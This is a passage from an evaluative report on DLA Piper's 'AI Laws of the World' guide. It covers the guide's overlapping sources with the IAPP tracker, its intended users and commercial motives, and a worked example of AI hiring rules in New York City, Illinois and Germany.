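It is tempting to treat two trackers that agree as two independent witnesses. Often they are not. The links in the January 2026 PDF show where the IAPP found its information, and other trackers are among its sources:

- For Egypt's charter on responsible AI and the national strategies of Peru and Turkey, it links to OECD.AI. Judging by their web addresses, documents for Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia, Japan and Mauritius also come from the OECD's database.
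- For a bill in Argentina, an ethics circular in Indonesia and a draft decree in South Korea, it links to Digital Policy Alert.
- For one item each in Singapore and Taiwan, it links to a further tracker, regulations.ai.
- For Chile's new data protection agency, it links to an article by DLA Piper.

Some of these links lead to copies of official documents, which is harmless. Links to somebody else's summary are riskier, because a mistake in the summary can spread. If DLA Piper misread the Chilean data protection law, for example, the IAPP might repeat the mistake, and a reader who compared the two would be reassured by their agreement.

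The same caution applies to checks of the guide itself. The audit of May 2026 relied on the Future of Privacy Forum for Japan and on the law firm CMS for part of the evidence on Peru. The IAPP links to the same publishers for those countries, so its agreement with them would add little evidence. The IAPP's text on Peru mentions the 2023 AI law but not its detailed regulation. It links to a CMS article on the approval of that regulation, so readers would have to follow the link to discover that DLA Piper's account was out of date.

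One link in the South Korean row, to a Reuters story, has a ChatGPT referral tag in its address, so someone probably found the story through the chatbot. This suggests another way compilers could end up with the same sources, since many of them may be asking similar tools similar questions.

Trackers can also have the same gap without copying from each other. Both DLA Piper and the IAPP omit a 2025 Turkish bill, so a reader who checked one against the other would not have discovered that it was missing.

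Disagreement between trackers is often more useful than agreement, because it gives the reader something specific to look up. DLA Piper's Nigerian law field, which the audit left open, lists two 2025 bills to set up AI institutes. The IAPP describes a late 2024 bill to regulate the use of AI and a broader bill, which lawmakers expected to pass in 2026, that would require impact assessments for high-risk systems. The guide's account looks incomplete. For Mauritius, DLA Piper reports that no law specifically addresses AI, while the IAPP lists financial services rules on "robotic and AI enabled advisory services" as in force. Both may be correct if DLA Piper left out rules for single industries, as it does in the UAE entry. But a firm that offers automated investment advice in Mauritius would need to read those rules and would not learn of them from the guide's law field.

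## Who uses the guide, and for what

DLA Piper presents *AI Laws of the World* mainly as a tool for businesses that operate in several countries, and for their in-house lawyers. There is far less evidence about who reads it. Searches have found no independent citation of the guide, though lawyers may still use it.

### Intended users

DLA Piper announced the guide in August 2025 on its website for in-house lawyers, saying that it "helps to address legal challenges, enhance compliance, and facilitate international business operations". The announcement does not mention policymakers or researchers. Mamo TCV Advocates, the Maltese contributor, recommends the comparison tool especially to multinationals that must comply with the laws of several jurisdictions.

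The US entry in the PDF stored on 14 May 2026 ends with the email addresses of two DLA Piper partners, Danny Tobey and Ashley Carr. A notice at the end of the PDF states that the publication is for general information, is "not legal advice" and does not create a lawyer-client relationship. A company that relied on a wrong date in the guide would therefore find it hard to argue that DLA Piper had advised it.

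The same notice includes the label "Attorney Advertising". Some US states, including New York, require lawyers to put this label on advertisements, and firms often add it as a precaution to anything that might count as one. The label is a reminder that the firm publishes the guide to promote itself, but it doesn't show that the content is unreliable.

### The commercial interest

On a favorable view, DLA Piper's interest in new business is why it can offer the guide for free. Readers get summaries by lawyers, some of whom practice in the country concerned, and the firm has a reputation to protect.

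The less favorable view is that a law firm gains most from an overview that raises a question without fully answering it. DLA Piper uses the guide as marketing. Its promotional website *The AI Year*, with the slogan "Make AI clarity your competitive advantage", links to the guide and invites visitors to subscribe to the firm's updates. The site also has a video on why companies should involve employment lawyers "from day one" when they introduce AI. The US PDF links to the lawyers' profiles but apparently not to the statutes it describes, though the web version may have more links.

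Both views are probably right to some extent. But there is no sign that the authors deliberately held anything back, and the commercial motive doesn't explain the errors well. In May 2026, the South Korean entry still treated a law already in force as a future one. This looks more like neglect, since the error would have made readers less likely to call a lawyer.

### Traces of use

Searches of the web, news sites, Wikipedia and two academic databases found no independent citation of the guide. They may have missed some, because neither database specializes in law and they did not include a separate search of government and parliamentary papers.

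The only documented endorsement from a practitioner is by Mamo TCV Advocates, which wrote that the guide "manages to accurately showcase the situation in each highlighted country". The firm is not an independent source, because it contributed to the guide and invited enquiries about it. There is no documented use by policymakers, university libraries or professional bodies.

The IAPP's tracker has left a few more traces:

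- A page on Futurium, a European Commission website for online discussion of policy, presents the IAPP tracker. This doesn't show that any official relied on it.
- The IAPP tracker was among the files for a law course at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic in spring 2024, more than a year before DLA Piper announced its guide.
- *AI Legislation Trackers*, an online list, includes the IAPP's and the OECD's trackers but not DLA Piper's. The latest year it mentions is 2024, so it may also be older than the guide.

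The IAPP had a head start of about two years, which could explain much of the difference.

Researchers cite law firms' summaries. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), an academic survey of AI rules, cites a page on California's AI laws by the firm Pillsbury and a review of state legislation by the Beckage Firm. A citation of DLA Piper's guide would not be surprising, and a general search could easily miss one in a reference list.

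Even a thorough search would understate how much lawyers use the guide, because an in-house lawyer might look up a country in it, find the name of a statute, and then cite only the statute in a confidential memo. A citation would not prove that a decision depended on the guide, because writers often add references for background or after reaching a conclusion. Visitor figures or a survey of in-house lawyers would be better evidence, but DLA Piper does not seem to have published either.

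### An example: screening job applicants

An employer might want to screen job applicants with AI in New York City, Illinois and Germany. Its lawyer could use the US PDF stored on 14 May 2026 and the German law field in the copy of 20 May.

The first step is to find the relevant passages. New York City and Illinois are both covered in the US entry, since the guide has no separate entries for states or cities. According to *AI Policy Tracker Tracker*, an online catalog of such resources, most trackers don't cover city rules, so DLA Piper deserves credit for including New York City's Local Law 144, which appears in six of the eleven fields. The Illinois law, HB3773, appears in only two. It is easy to miss in the law field, where the first passage on Illinois is about AI in therapy and the one on HB3773 comes two pages later.

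**New York City.** The law field gives a good outline of Local Law 144, which covers "automated employment decision tools" used in hiring and promotion. Employers have three duties:

- to have an independent auditor check the tool each year for disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages candidates of a particular race, ethnicity or sex
- to publish a summary of the results on their website
- to tell candidates about the tool and their right to request an alternative screening process.

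Another field identifies the enforcing agency, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

The lawyer now knows to arrange an audit but still needs the law itself and the city's rules. The entry omits how much influence a tool must have on a decision before the law applies, how early candidates must receive the notice, and how large the fines are. It is also inconsistent, because the "Human oversight" field includes a fourth duty that the law field omits, to provide "human-readable explanations" of how the tool may influence hiring.

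Illinois's HB3773 amended the state's Human Rights Act. Since 1 January 2026, it has required employers to notify applicants and workers if they use AI for hiring, discipline, dismissal or other workplace purposes, and it prohibits discriminatory uses of AI. The guide's "User transparency" field includes New York City's notice requirement but leaves out the Illinois one, so a lawyer who read only that field would miss it.

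The lawyer would have to check the statute and any state rules for what the notice must contain. The US entry also does not mention Illinois's 2019 law on the use of AI to analyze video interviews, or the state's biometric privacy law, which could matter if the tool scans faces or voices.

The "High-risk AI" field doesn't help with either place because it covers only Colorado. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) reports that Colorado has since limited its law, so even the Colorado text needs checking. The fairness field could also mislead readers about federal law. It reports that federal agencies' efforts to apply existing laws to AI bias have "almost entirely ended", but rejected applicants can still sue employers under federal civil rights law.

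**Germany.** More than 40 percent of German companies used AI in 2025, according to GÖRG's *AI in employment* (2025), so many employers there may face similar questions. Germany has no general AI law of its own, as The Legal 500 confirms, and the guide rightly directs the lawyer to the EU AI Act. The law field gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for "Annex III high-risk AI systems" but does not mention that Annex III includes recruitment. Chambers and Partners states that recruitment tools are high-risk. The German entry's "High-risk AI" field may also say so, but there is no known copy of it.

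Next, the lawyer has to check when the high-risk rules start to apply. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026 to postpone them. Thirteen days later, the guide still described the delay only as a Commission proposal. The lapse was small because the agreement was not yet law, but it would have mattered to an employer preparing for August. The Commission had proposed 2 December 2027 as the latest start date for Annex III systems, and the lawyer would need the final amendment to confirm the new date. Chambers and Partners also gives August 2026, so consulting it would not have helped.

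The German law field doesn't cover employment law. Many German companies have a works council, an elected body that represents employees and must consent to certain measures. Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026) warns that a measure introduced without the required consent may have no legal effect until the council agrees or a conciliation committee decides the matter. Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act also requires employers to inform employees and their representatives about a high-risk system, and employers who don't risk fines. That duty concerns existing staff, so it matters most if the tool also ranks internal candidates. Article 26(11) requires employers to inform the applicants.

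Finally, the lawyer has to check data protection and equality law. Hogan Lovells' *AI in German Employment* considers the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and German legislation together with the AI Act. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so it would be risky to let the tool reject applicants without human involvement. The guide's German law field covers none of this, so it would be sensible to consult DLA Piper's data protection guide next, and then a German employment lawyer.

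### Drafting laws and doing research

Someone drafting an AI law could use the eleven fields as a checklist of topics the law may need to cover. The "Definitions" field is probably the most useful, because it quotes legal texts.

The US entry has three definitions. The federal one covers systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Colorado's also covers implicit objectives and adds "content" to the list of outputs, so it fits generative AI more clearly. The Australian government's proposed definition, which DLA Piper quotes in the copy of 20 May 2026, is very close to Colorado's. Utah defines only generative AI, and limits it to systems that work with "limited or no human oversight". A drafter might notice a possible loophole, since a company could argue that its staff supervise the system too closely for the definition to apply.

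The Canadian law field is useful in a different way because it explains why a bill ran into trouble, which few other law fields do. The government packaged its AI bill with major privacy reforms, which left Parliament less time for the AI provisions. It had also held little public consultation beforehand and left important details to later regulations, so much of the bill had to be rewritten during the debate.

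The guide has no fields for exemptions, territorial scope, the cost of compliance or whether a rule has worked. A drafter who needs a more systematic comparison could start with *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which proposes a taxonomy for comparing AI regulations across countries and over time and applies it to China and Brazil, among others.

The guide has further gaps for researchers. The US PDF usually gives the dates when a law passed and took effect, but not the votes, amendments or earlier versions of the bill. The Brazilian law field gives more of the bill's history (the date of the proposal, the Senate's approval and the remaining steps) but also leaves out the votes and amendments. The only known downloads are PDFs, with no spreadsheet or other data file in the stored copies. There is also no sign of a public archive of earlier entries, so a researcher studying how the law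 or the guide has changed would depend on copies stored by others.

The guide also has little information on enforcement. *AI Policy Tracker Tracker* finds the same gap across trackers in general. The US entry describes a few cases, including federal charges against a startup founder who allegedly defrauded investors of over USD 42 million by passing off manual work as AI. But it has no enforcement figures for Local Law 144, so a researcher who wants to know how often New York City has fined employers would have to ask the city.
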